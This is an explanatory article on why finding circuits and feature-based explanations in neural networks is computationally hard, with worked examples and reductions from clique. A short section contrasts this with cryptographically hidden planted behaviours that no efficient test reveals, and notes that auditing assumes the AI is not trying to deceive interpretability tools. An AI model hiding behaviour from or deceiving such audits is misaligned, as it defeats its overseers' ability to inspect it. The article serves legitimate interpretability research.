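# Finding circuits in neural networks: computational hardness when nothing is hidden, compared with cryptographic hiding

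## What would it mean to read knowledge out of a network, and what could prevent it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. A neural network is a program built from simple arithmetic units, called neurons, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them example by example until the outputs fit the data. The people who build a network therefore decide how it learns without knowing what it has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, starts from this gap.

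A network that predicts well on new data has usually learned some real regularity. If researchers could find that regularity in the network and state it in usable form, they would learn something about the world that no person had to discover first. Two obstacles may prevent this. Finding a short, accurate description of the network may take too long, even though every weight can be inspected and nobody has hidden anything. Or somebody may have planted a behaviour in the network and used cryptography to disguise it so well that no practical test reveals it.

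### Microscope AI

The proposal to use networks as sources of knowledge is called microscope AI. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah led an interpretability team at the AI company OpenAI at the time. Many plans for advanced AI involve agents, systems that take actions in the world. Olah's alternative was to train a network only to predict, examine it with interpretability tools, and let people act on what they find. His example is Google Translate. Instead of using it to translate sentences, people would extract the linguistic knowledge that the network learned in order to translate, in a form they could read.

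In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger turned the idea into a procedure. Researchers first train a predictive model, checking throughout training that it performs no optimisation of its own, meaning that it does not search for whatever would best serve some goal. They then study what the model has learned about the data and use that to guide human decisions. Hubinger left the check partly unresolved. A model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent in this situation?" seems to need some optimisation, so the line between modelling and optimising may not be sharp.

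The other open question is how much effort this would take. Hubinger thought that training strong predictors would be feasible but did not know how hard it would be to extract what they had learned. Olah conceded that microscopes would probably lose to agents in open competition, but believed that very thorough interpretability was possible. Olah pictured something like decompiling a network into faithful code that people could understand, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel. The intuition is that someone who inspects every neuron will eventually finish. Whether that takes years or longer than the age of the universe depends on how the effort grows with the size of the network, which is the subject of computational complexity theory.

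*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) collects similar intuitions from neuroscience, psychology and linguistics. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network and switch any of them off at will, which they cannot do in a living brain, and many have concluded that explaining the network must be comparatively easy. Some hold that a network with human-like performance already contains a theory of the ability in question. It does, but only in the sense that a printout of its weights does, and the printout explains nothing. Adolfi and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard, which requires that people can query an explanation efficiently and that extracting it is feasible with real resources.

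An ordinary trained network comes with no answer key, so it is hard to check whether a reading of it is correct. Researchers get around this by putting a known rule into a network and asking someone who does not know the rule to recover it. Olah's team did this in an "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for instance so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher receives only the altered network and has to work out the exact change with interpretability tools, without looking at the images it gets wrong. The second researcher is scored on how closely the diagnosis matches the change. A planted rule may be easier or harder to find than one that arose on its own in training, so these scores may not show how well the same tools work on ordinary networks.

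### Circuits in a network of seven neurons

The field's terms are easiest to define using a network small enough to work out by hand. The example below is a multi-layer perceptron, the type of network that Adolfi and colleagues analyse. It has layers of neurons, and each layer feeds the next.

The network has two input neurons, each set to 0 or 1. The middle layer has four neurons, and each outputs 0 if its sum is negative. Neuron A copies the first input and B copies the second. C adds the two inputs and subtracts 1, so it is active only when both are on. D adds the inputs and subtracts 2, so it is never active. The output neuron computes A + B − 2C + D − 1 and gives 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

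| Inputs | A | B | C | D | Total | Output | Output with C removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The network computes "exactly one input is on". That sentence is the knowledge that a successful reading would deliver.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers take to produce some behaviour. Here the components are neurons and the connections among them. In the large language models that Barez and colleagues survey, they can also be whole blocks of the network, or "features", which are patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a concept. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the computation, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges.

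Ablating a neuron means setting its value to zero and letting the rest of the network run. Ablating C on the input (1, 1) changes the output from 0 to 1, so C matters there. Ablating C on (1, 0) changes nothing, because C was already at zero. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice, as critics of the method have pointed out, and it can misrepresent what a neuron does in the intact network. Activation patching avoids this problem by inserting a value that the neuron took on another input. If we run the network on (1, 0) but give C the value 1 that it has on (1, 1), the total falls to −2 and the output changes from 1 to 0. Patching therefore shows that C can affect the output on (1, 0), which ablation does not show.

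A circuit is faithful on a set of inputs if its outputs match the full network's on all of them. It is sufficient if they match when everything outside the circuit is removed. On the input (1, 0), the first input neuron, A and the output neuron form a sufficient circuit, using three of the network's seven neurons. This is local faithfulness, which covers only the given inputs. Global faithfulness covers every possible input and requires six neurons in this network, all except the idle D.

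The last column of the table shows why the difference matters. With C removed, the network computes "at least one input is on". That circuit agrees with the full network on three of the four possible inputs, so a researcher whose test set lacked (1, 1) would read out the wrong rule with a perfect score. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) connects this kind of failure with the "interpretability illusions" that experimenters have reported, in which a simplified account fits the test data but fails elsewhere. Most practical work could fail this way. Barez and colleagues divide circuit research into studies that explain the answer to one query and studies that explain a capability, represented by a dataset of queries. Both are local, since even the dataset is a finite sample.

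Finding a faithful circuit is trivial if size does not matter, because the entire network is one. The difficulty comes from requiring the circuit to be small. Olah's Linux-sized program would not have to meet that requirement, though people would still have to navigate it.

### Classes of hard problems

A network of seven neurons has 128 subsets of neurons, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. A network of 300 neurons has about 10^90 subsets, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and each additional neuron doubles the number. Complexity theorists contrast this growth with polynomial time, in which the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. They call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, and write P for the class of such problems. For example, running a given circuit on a given input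 takes polynomial time.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a network has a circuit of at most 50 neurons that gives the same output as the full network on a given input. The circuit itself is the proof, and running it once on that input checks it, but finding the circuit may be harder.

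A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof. One example is robustness, the question of whether the output on a given input stays the same no matter which ten neurons are removed from a certain group. A single set of ten whose removal changes the output proves that the answer is no. Proving that the answer is yes seems to require checking every set.

Requiring global faithfulness leads to a class above both. The problem is then whether *there is* a small circuit that agrees with the network *for all* inputs. One run is no longer enough to verify a candidate circuit, because a network with 100 binary input variables has about 10^30 possible inputs, and the circuit might fail on any one of them. Problems of the form "there is … such that for all …" make up the class Σ2p, in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

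Problems of counting how many solutions exist form the class #P. In the small network, 16 of the 128 subsets are sufficient on the input (1, 0) and only 2 are sufficient globally. The count matters in practice because a heuristic search is more likely to find a good circuit when there are many of them.

Theorists compare the difficulty of problems by reduction. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of every instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that a solution to the second gives a solution to the first. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. This is the clique problem, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups. A second problem is to find 300 users among whom *no*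 two are friends. Swapping "friends" and "not friends" throughout the network turns the first problem into the second, so any method for the second also solves the first, and the second must be at least as hard.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Clique is one of tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, and a fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for all. Adolfi and colleagues prove that circuit finding is hard by translating clique *into* circuit finding. A translation in the other direction would show only that circuit finding is no harder than clique.

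Worst-case hardness means that no efficient algorithm solves every instance of a problem. Many instances may still be easy, perhaps including all those that arise in practice. Average-case hardness means that no efficient algorithm succeeds on typical instances drawn from a stated distribution. Cryptography needs average-case hardness because a cipher that resists attack only on rare messages is useless.

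NP-hardness is a worst-case notion. Adolfi and colleagues defend its use by arguing that little is known about the structure of real interpretability problems, so it makes sense to ask first what can be solved without extra assumptions. They also think experiments so far are consistent with the pessimistic picture. Fortnow, however, cautions in his post that even if P and NP differ, practical solvers may work well on the problems people care about.

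### Is P versus NP still open?

All of these hardness results are conditional, because an NP-hard problem lies beyond polynomial time only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. AI systems settled many famous problems in 2026, but P versus NP was still open in early December. In early November, Fortnow listed it among the problems that AI had not solved, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). On 3 December, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics, and expected P ≠ NP to be true but to remain unproved for a lifetime.

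Some of the results on circuits depend on a stronger conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. Roughly, the conjecture is that for certain problems, such as clique, the running time still explodes when some quantity, such as the size of the clique, stays small. Stronger conjectures are riskier, and one of them has just been refuted. The exponential-time hypothesis was the conjecture that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of logical constraints on three variables each, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some constant c > 0. Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation and Anthropic, another AI company, released its own.

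The damage to the theory of circuit finding is limited. The new algorithm's running time, about 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), still outgrows every polynomial, so P ≠ NP is unaffected. The exponential-time hypothesis implied FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation removes one reason to believe that conjecture but does not show it to be false. The algorithm also does not help with actual networks. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers anything that could fit into a computer.

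### Two barriers, two kinds of remedy

If an auditor spends a month on a network and finds no rule worth reporting, there may be no such rule, there may be one that was too hard to find, or someone may have deliberately hidden one. The auditor's results would be the same in all three cases.

If the search is too hard, the auditor can change the task. A circuit somewhat larger than the smallest may be enough, or one that is faithful on the inputs that matter for the auditor's purpose. Engineers can try to train networks with a simpler internal structure. The auditor can also translate local circuit problems into satisfiability problems, for which good general-purpose solvers exist. These methods might not work, but no opponent is trying to make them fail, and the instances that arise in practice may be easier than the worst case.

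Better search may not help at all against deliberate concealment. If a planted behaviour is cryptographically undetectable, no efficient test, including any not yet invented, can distinguish the altered network from a clean one. Defenders then have to control who trains the network and on what data, or change the weights in a way that would disable a planted behaviour without first finding it.

Which barrier matters more depends partly on where the network came from. A laboratory that trains its own predictor on its own data, as in microscope AI, mainly faces the hard search, unless someone has tampered with the data or the training code. Hubinger adds that even without human sabotage, auditing depends on the AI itself not trying to deceive the tools. A network downloaded from a stranger could present both barriers.

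## Which circuit-finding problems are proved hard, and how do the proofs work?

In the basic problem that Adolfi and colleagues posed in 2024, the searcher can see the whole network. The input is a multi-layer perceptron M with all its weights, an input vector x, and a whole number u no larger than the number of neurons in M. The question is whether M contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output on x as M itself. The 2025 version also asks for the circuit. Any method that finds the circuit also answers the yes-or-no question, so a proof that the question is hard shows that the search is hard too.

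Each layer of the perceptron multiplies the previous layer's values by a weight matrix W, adds a list of constants b, called biases, and replaces negative results with zero. In symbols, hᵢ = max(0, hᵢ₋₁Wᵢ + bᵢ), starting from h₀ = x. In the seven-neuron network, for example, "subtract 1" is a bias of −1. The output neuron instead gives 1 or 0, using the same threshold as in that network. The size of a circuit is its number of neurons.

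### Turning a graph into a network

Adolfi and colleagues prove the problem NP-hard by translating clique into it. Clique is the problem of finding k people who are all friends with one another. An instance consists of the number k and a graph with a set V of vertices (the people) and a set E of edges (the friendships), each joining two vertices.

Suppose five people, P, Q, R, S and T, have six friendships, PQ, QR, PR, RS, ST and TP, and k = 3. The translation creates one neuron for each person, one for each friendship, an input neuron and an output neuron, which makes |V| + |E| + 2 = 13 neurons in four layers.

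| Layer | Neurons | Incoming weights | Bias | Value when the input is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | one | none | none | 1 |
| Vertex | P, Q, R, S, T | 1 from the input neuron | 0 | 1 each |
| Edge | PQ, QR, PR, RS, ST, TP | 1 from each of its two vertices, 0 from the others | −1 | 1 each |
| Output | one | 1 from every edge neuron | −3 | total 3, so output 1 |

An edge neuron receives 2 when both of its vertices are present and 1 when only one is. Its bias of −1 makes it active only if both are present. The output neuron's bias subtracts k(k−1)/2, the number of pairs among k people, which is 3 here, so the neuron outputs 1 only if at least three edge neurons are active. In the full network, all six are active.

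With u = k(k−1)/2 + k + 2 = 8, the problem is to find a circuit of at most 8 neurons that still outputs 1. The circuit must include the input and output neurons, which leaves six. At least three of those six must be edge neurons, so at most three can be vertex neurons. Every active edge neuron needs both of its vertices in the circuit, and three vertices can have three edges among them only if every pair is connected. The three people must therefore be mutual friends. P, Q and R are, so the circuit made of their vertex neurons, their three edge neurons, the input neuron and the output neuron works. It is the only one of the 1,287 ways to choose 8 of the 13 neurons that does.

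Rearranging the six friendships can change the answer. Suppose P and Q are each friends with R, S and T, and there are no other friendships. The network again has 13 neurons and outputs 1. But no three people are mutual friends, so activating three edge neurons requires at least four vertex neurons. The smallest sufficient circuit therefore has 9 neurons, and the answer for u = 8 is no.

The argument is the same for larger graphs. A circuit within the size limit needs at least k(k−1)/2 edge neurons, so it can have at most k vertex neurons. Only a clique of k vertices has that many edges among so few vertices. Graphs with fewer than k(k−1)/2 edges need separate treatment, because the full network then outputs 0 and almost any fragment does too. Such a graph cannot contain a clique of k vertices, so the answer is no without any search.

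Building the network takes little time, since it needs only one neuron per vertex and one per edge. A fast algorithm for finding circuits would therefore also find cliques quickly. For 1,000 people with 100,000 friendships and k = 20, the network has 101,002 neurons and the circuit has 212. Finding that circuit would identify 20 people who are all friends with each other, out of about 3 × 10^41 possible groups of 20.

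Nothing in this network is hidden. Its weights are all 0 or 1, and every neuron has an obvious meaning, such as "P is present" or "P and Q are both present". It is also easy to see that the whole network copies its input, which is 0 or 1. Yet a researcher could label every neuron correctly and still be unable to find the smallest circuit that is enough to do this. On this basis, Adolfi and colleagues reject the idea that full access to a network makes it easy to explain.

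One shortcut is to delete neurons one at a time, keeping each deletion that leaves the output unchanged. One automated method that Adolfi and colleagues examine works similarly, removing components whose loss changes the behaviour only slightly. In the first graph, if a researcher deletes P first, the output is still 1 because QR, RS and ST are still active. After removing the three edge neurons that depended on P, the researcher has 9 neurons left and cannot remove any of them without changing the output. This circuit is minimal, since it has no smaller sufficient circuit inside it, but it is not the minimum, because the first deletion ruled out the 8-neuron circuit, which includes P.

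### Results for other kinds of circuit

Adolfi and colleagues also analyse problems modelled on the other common experiments, in which researchers look for something other than a sufficient circuit. The table gives their results, with "open" where they did not determine the complexity.

| Problem | What the searcher must find or decide | Local version | Global version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | At most u neurons that reproduce the output on their own | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete |
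| Minimal sufficient circuit of any size | A sufficient circuit with no smaller one inside it | open | open |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | A sufficient circuit and one neuron whose removal breaks it | polynomial time | open |
| Counting | The number of sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Ablation | At most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2p |
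| Clamping | At most u neurons that change the output when held at a fixed value | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2p |
| Patching | At most k neurons whose values from one input carry its output over to other inputs | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2p |
| Necessary circuit | At most k neurons, at least one of which is in every sufficient circuit | NP-hard, in Σ2p | NP-hard, in Σ2p |
| Robustness | Whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons or fewer from a group H | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π2p |
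| Gnostic neurons | At least k neurons that are active for one set of inputs and not for another | polynomial time | open |

"NP-hard, in Σ2p" means that the problem is at least as hard as everything in NP and no harder than Σ2p, but its exact complexity within that range is unknown. Problems in Π2p have the form "for all … there is", which reverses the order of the quantifiers in Σ2p.

The seven-neuron network, in which A and B copy the two inputs and C is active only when both are on, has easy examples of most of these. Ablating C solves the ablation problem on the input (1, 1), and clamping C at 1 solves the clamping problem on (1, 0). Patching works by recording C's value on (1, 1) and inserting it in runs on (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both outputs then become 0, as on (1, 1). A is in every circuit that is sufficient on (1, 0), so it is a necessary circuit of size one. C is also a gnostic neuron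 for "both inputs are on". The term comes from neuroscience, where such cells are also called grandmother neurons.

Gnostic neurons are easy to find because a researcher can test each neuron separately. The researcher only has to run the network once on each input, record all the activities, and keep the neurons that reach the threshold on every input in one set and on none in the other. The hard problems involve combinations of neurons, where the effect of removing one neuron depends on which others remain.

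The same interaction explains why the cells for minimal circuits are open. In the networks built from graphs, deleting neurons one at a time always ends in a minimal circuit, because no weight is negative and removing more neurons can never restore the original output. Ordinary networks have negative weights. On the input (1, 1), the seven-neuron network outputs 0. Removing C changes the output to 1, but removing A and B as well changes it back to 0. A circuit may therefore break whichever single neuron is deleted and still contain a smaller sufficient circuit, which a researcher could reach only by removing several neurons at once. Adolfi and colleagues do not settle whether an efficient method can always find a minimal circuit. If the circuit must also have at most u neurons, the local problem is NP-complete again, because any sufficient circuit within the limit contains a minimal one.

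Finding necessary circuits is unusual in that even the local version of the problem may lie above NP. To verify that a proposed set is necessary, a researcher has to rule out every sufficient circuit that avoids it, and cannot do that with one run of the network. Necessary circuits would be especially useful for safety work, because intervening on one is sure to affect the behaviour, even if the network has several backup circuits for it.

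Counting circuits of a required size is at least as hard as counting cliques, or groups of k mutual friends, which is #P-hard. This follows because the translation from clique matches each clique to exactly one circuit of the required size. Researchers therefore have no efficient general way to tell in advance whether good circuits are common enough in a network for a heuristic search to find one.

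A second proof by Adolfi and colleagues starts from vertex cover, the problem of choosing k vertices that touch every edge of a graph. They convert the graph into a five-layer network of |V| + 2|E| + 2 neurons, which has a sufficient circuit of size 2|E| + k + 2 exactly when the graph has such a cover. They use this proof to rule out certain approximate solutions.

### Why a shallow network or a small circuit does not help

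NP-hardness concerns how the running time grows with the whole instance. That growth might still depend mostly on one feature, such as the network's depth, which engineers could keep small. Parameterised complexity theory studies this possibility. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter p if some algorithm solves it in at most f(p) · n^c steps, where n is the size of the instance, c is a constant, and f depends only on p but may grow extremely fast.

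The requirement that c stay constant is strong. Finding ten mutual friends among 10,000 people by trying every group of ten means checking about 3 × 10^33 groups, because the exponent of n grows with k. An algorithm that took 2^k · n² steps would need about 10^11, which a computer can manage. Under the conjecture FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm solves clique in f(k) · n^c steps with c constant, whatever the function f. Problems at least as hard as clique in this sense are called W[1]-hard.

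The network built from a graph shows why keeping the obvious parameters small does not help. It always has four layers, one input neuron and one output neuron. Its weights are never larger than 1, and its biases depend only on the clique size k. The target circuit also has four layers, and its width and total size depend only on k. When the graph grows and k stays fixed, only the network's two middle layers grow. An algorithm that was fast whenever all the other quantities were small would therefore find small cliques quickly in graphs of any size.

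Adolfi and colleagues therefore prove the sufficient-circuit problem W[1]-hard for many parameters taken together. These include the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, and its largest weight and bias, as well as the same features of the circuit and the circuit's size and width. Keeping the depth, the weights and the requested circuit all small at once does not, in general, guarantee that circuits will be easier to find.

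The result for circuit size is perhaps the most surprising, because it concerns searches for only a few neurons. Trying every set of 8 neurons takes polynomial time, roughly n^8 steps for a network of n neurons. But a network with a million neurons has about 2 × 10^43 such sets, and allowing a ninth neuron multiplies that number by about 100,000. If the conjecture is true, no algorithm can avoid this growth in general.

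Adolfi and colleagues also prove that the hardness disappears if the network's depth and width are both small. This helps little in practice, because such a network is small enough to search exhaustively. Their list of hard parameters does not include width alone, and the clique construction does not show hardness for narrow networks, because its middle layers widen as the graph grows.

Checking robustness is a more useful exception. The researcher chooses a group H of neurons and checks whether the output stays the same when any k or fewer of them are removed. If H has 20 neurons, there are about a million subsets to try, and each takes one run of the network. The number of subsets doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the network, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of H. With 60 neurons, however, there are about 10^18 subsets. The method suits an auditor who already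 suspects that a few particular neurons act as backups for one another.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that the global version of robustness is tractable when both H and the number of input neurons are small. With 20 binary inputs, the researcher would have to repeat the million runs for each of about a million possible inputs. It is an open question whether a small H is enough by itself.

### From the test set to every input

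The clique construction also proves that finding global circuits is NP-hard. The network has a single input neuron, so with binary inputs it can receive only 0 or 1. On input 0, the network and all its circuits output 0, so any circuit that is faithful on input 1 is faithful on both. The proof of the stronger result, that the global problem is Σ2p-complete, requires networks where a circuit can be faithful on one input but not on others.

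The extra difficulty comes from checking a proposed circuit, because finding an input on which it fails may itself be hard. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) had already shown the same pattern for explanations in terms of input features, where checking a candidate is coNP-complete and finding a smallest one is Σ2p-complete.

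One approach to the global problem alternates between two searches. The researcher first finds the smallest circuit that is faithful on a test set, then looks for an input on which it fails, adds that input to the test set and starts again. In the seven-neuron network, suppose the test set is (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The smallest faithful circuit has five neurons (the two inputs, the output, A and B), but it fails on (1, 1). Once (1, 1) is in the test set, the search returns the correct six-neuron circuit. One correction is enough here, but a large network may need an enormous number.

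Good satisfiability solvers could help with each of the two searches, since each is a problem in NP. But the whole global problem is Σ2p-complete, so it can't be translated into a single satisfiability problem in polynomial time unless NP and Σ2p are the same class, which few theorists expect. Adolfi and colleagues establish this separation between local and global problems for sufficient circuits and conjecture that it holds for the other problems too.

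The separation matters in practice because a researcher who looks for the smallest circuit that is faithful on a dataset will tend to discard components that matter only outside that dataset. Better search makes this problem worse, since a perfect search on the three-input test set removes C and loses the correct rule, which a careless search would have kept if it had left C in place.

In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) measured the exact size of such a gap, for parts of the input instead of neurons. Simas took a fixed classifier of handwritten digits that received each image as 16 blocks, with four possible values per block, and looked for the smallest set of blocks that determined all its decisions. On 510 distinct held-out test images, 11 blocks were enough. Over all 4^16 possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, the smallest set had 15 blocks.

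For each of the four additional blocks, Simas found a pair of inputs showing that the block was needed. In one pair, the inputs differed only in the top-left block but were classified differently. The 11-block set omitted that block, so it could not be used to determine both classifications. Many of the 4.3 billion inputs presumably look nothing like digits, and a user who submits only ordinary digits may never encounter such a pair. The missing blocks matter more if the classifier accepts arbitrary inputs or if somebody is trying to make it fail.

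Simas could settle the question for all 4.3 billion inputs without trying each one because the classifier was a decision tree. The tree divides the inputs into regions and makes the same decision throughout each one, and there were few enough regions to compare. Compact programs in general don't have this structure. Simas proves that even checking whether one input variable can be left out is coNP-complete for systems described by Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates.

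Adolfi and colleagues say that the separation partly explains the interpretability illusions that experimenters have observed. The explanation is only partial because a circuit can pass on an incomplete dataset and fail elsewhere, and this would happen even if P equalled NP. The complexity result explains why the mistake is hard to correct, since there is probably no efficient procedure that always finds the smallest globally faithful circuit. It does not predict how often a circuit found in practice will fail, or whether it will fail on inputs that anyone cares about.

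### Perceptrons, single neurons and binary outputs

These theorems are all about multi-layer perceptrons, but large language models are transformers. A transformer combines perceptron layers with attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Adolfi and colleagues argue that their results bear on transformers because transformers contain perceptrons. This holds for searches at the level of single neurons, and hardness carries over to any class of networks that includes the hard perceptrons as special cases.

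Much practical work, however, uses units larger than neurons. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, a 2025 paper, treats each perceptron layer as one node and usually splits each attention head into four. A transformer with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer then has 588 nodes, far fewer than its neurons. Those nodes still have about 10^177 subsets, too many to try them all, but the theorems about neurons do not show that this coarser search is hard. The search also gives less detailed results, since a circuit that includes an entire perceptron layer does not explain what happens among the thousands of neurons inside it. Adolfi and colleagues chose single neurons because they consider them closer to the computations that the network performs.

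Some of the proofs also rely on binary inputs and outputs. In the clique network, a circuit with two active edge neurons fails because the output neuron gives 0 instead of 1. Language models produce a continuous score for each possible next word, and researchers often accept a circuit whose scores are close to the full model's. Adolfi and colleagues give examples in which continuous outputs change the complexity and others in which they don't, and they suggest studying approximation of the output in future work.

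The hard networks have weights constructed for the proofs, not learned in training. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training might produce structure that makes circuits easier to find. Redundancy is one candidate. If a network contained many different small circuits for the same behaviour, a searcher would need to find only one.

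## Are explanations by input features, or by simpler models, easier to find?

A researcher who cannot find a small circuit could instead look for the parts of the input that determined the network's output, or for a simpler model that behaves in the same way. For general networks, the smallest explanation by input features is at least as hard to find as a small circuit. It is hard to verify that a simpler model matches the network on every input, and simpler models become easy to find only when the rules for matching them to the network are so loose that a match means little.

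### Sufficient reasons

Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant owns a house, or has both a job and savings. If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule is f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃). An applicant with all three is the input (1, 1, 1), and the house alone guarantees approval.

The set {x₁} is therefore a sufficient reason for this decision, meaning a set of input features whose values fix the output whatever values the other features take. The set {x₂, x₃} is also a sufficient reason. It is minimal, because neither a job nor savings is enough alone, but {x₁} is smaller and is the minimum.

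Checking a circuit on one input takes one run. Checking a sufficient reason takes more, because the output must stay the same for every combination of values that the other features can take. A single combination that changes the output proves that a candidate fails, so this checking problem is in coNP.

Checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason is also coNP-hard, because neurons can act as logic gates. Neuron C in the seven-neuron network, which adds two inputs and subtracts 1, is an AND gate, and a neuron that computes max(0, 1 − x) is a NOT gate. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló and colleagues use such gates to turn any logical formula into an equivalent network in polynomial time. A method for checking sufficient reasons could then decide whether a formula is always true, which is a standard coNP-complete problem. We build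 the formula's network and run it on one input. If the output is 0, the formula is not always true. If the output is 1, the formula is always true exactly when the empty set is a sufficient reason, which means that the output stays 1 however the features change.

Practical tools often run a weaker test. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) look for a small set of pixels that preserves the classification when a fixed masking value replaces all the others. Each test requires one run of the classifier, and their method takes about six seconds per image on a standard classifier. In one photograph, a small set of pixels was enough for the label "ladybug" when the rest were masked, but revealing a few more pixels changed the label to a young newt, so the first set was not a sufficient reason.

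### Trees, linear models and networks

Barceló and colleagues compared networks with two kinds of model usually considered easy to interpret. A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The loan rule is a linear model that approves an applicant if 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 is at least zero. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), the features contribute 2, 1 and 1. To find the smallest reason for approval, the researcher selects features, largest contribution first, until the total stays at zero or above even if the remaining features take their worst values. Here x₁ alone is enough. This method takes polynomial time for any linear model.

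A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a decision. The features along the path are always a sufficient reason, but not always the smallest. If a tree for the loan rule tests the job first and the savings second, it approves the applicant (1, 1, 1) without testing the house. The path gives {x₂, x₃}, although the smaller set {x₁} is also sufficient. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a tree's decision is NP-complete.

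For multi-layer perceptrons, the same task is Σ2p-complete, whereas finding a small circuit for one input is NP-complete. So if the two classes differ, explaining a single decision by its input features is harder in the worst case than explaining it by neurons.

Explanations remain hard to find even when the network is shallow. A network with one hidden layer can represent any rule that lists several combinations of features, each enough for approval. Each hidden neuron detects one combination, and the output neuron is active if any hidden neuron is. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding minimum reasons is Σ2p-hard for rules of this form. It also proves that explaining a model is intractable even if it combines the votes of only two linear models, although each is easy to explain alone. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*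 (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) cites Adolfi and colleagues among those who showed that the search remains hard with a single hidden layer.

Narrow networks are no easier to check. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that deciding whether an output condition holds for every input is coNP-complete for networks with one input number between 0 and 1 and four neurons in each hidden layer. The proof encodes the truth values of many logical variables in the digits of the single input, so the network needs depth but almost no width.

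Keeping the features separate does help. A neural additive model has one small network per feature and adds up their outputs, so a researcher can rank features by how far each could move the total, as in a linear model. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues use this ranking to find a smallest reason. After preprocessing each small network, their method needs a number of calls to a verification tool that grows only logarithmically with the number of features. Such a tool proves that no input in a given range breaks a condition, and each call can be slow. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the search takes polynomial time if each feature has only a few possible values, but is coNP-hard for additive networks with continuous features.

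An additive model cannot represent interactions between features, so it could not learn "exactly one input is on", the rule of the seven-neuron network. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) allows each small network to read several features, up to a fixed number. This makes the problem Σ2p-hard again, as it is for unrestricted networks. The paper recovers efficient methods when the groups of interacting features overlap little, or when the reason has to meet a stricter definition that lets each small network be analysed separately.

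### Reasons that hold with high probability

A reason that must always preserve the output can be very long. Researchers can instead require it to preserve the output with a chosen minimum probability when the other features take random values. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), having a job is enough to preserve the approval in three cases out of four.

This relaxation makes the exact problem harder. Wäldchen and colleagues proved in 2021 that deciding whether a Boolean circuit's output has such a reason of a given size is NP^PP-complete (reported in Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021, *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*). PP is the class of problems about whether more than half of a large set of cases meet some condition. A problem in NP^PP involves searching for a candidate when checking each one requires solving a problem in PP. NP^PP contains all of Σ2p.

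Fixing more features can also lower the probability. For example, the lender approves an applicant with a job and savings but no house, the input (0, 1, 1). The lender approves five of the eight possible applicants, so the probability is 5/8 with no features fixed. Fixing "no house" reduces it to 1/4. A researcher who deletes features one at a time may therefore stop at a set that still contains a smaller valid reason. Even a minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard to find for a decision tree.

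Blanc and colleagues avoided these results by settling for a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm only needs to run the model, not see its weights. At each step it fixes the feature that most reduces the output's sensitivity to random noise. In effect, it follows one path through a decision tree that approximates the model, without building the rest of the tree, which may be too large to write down.

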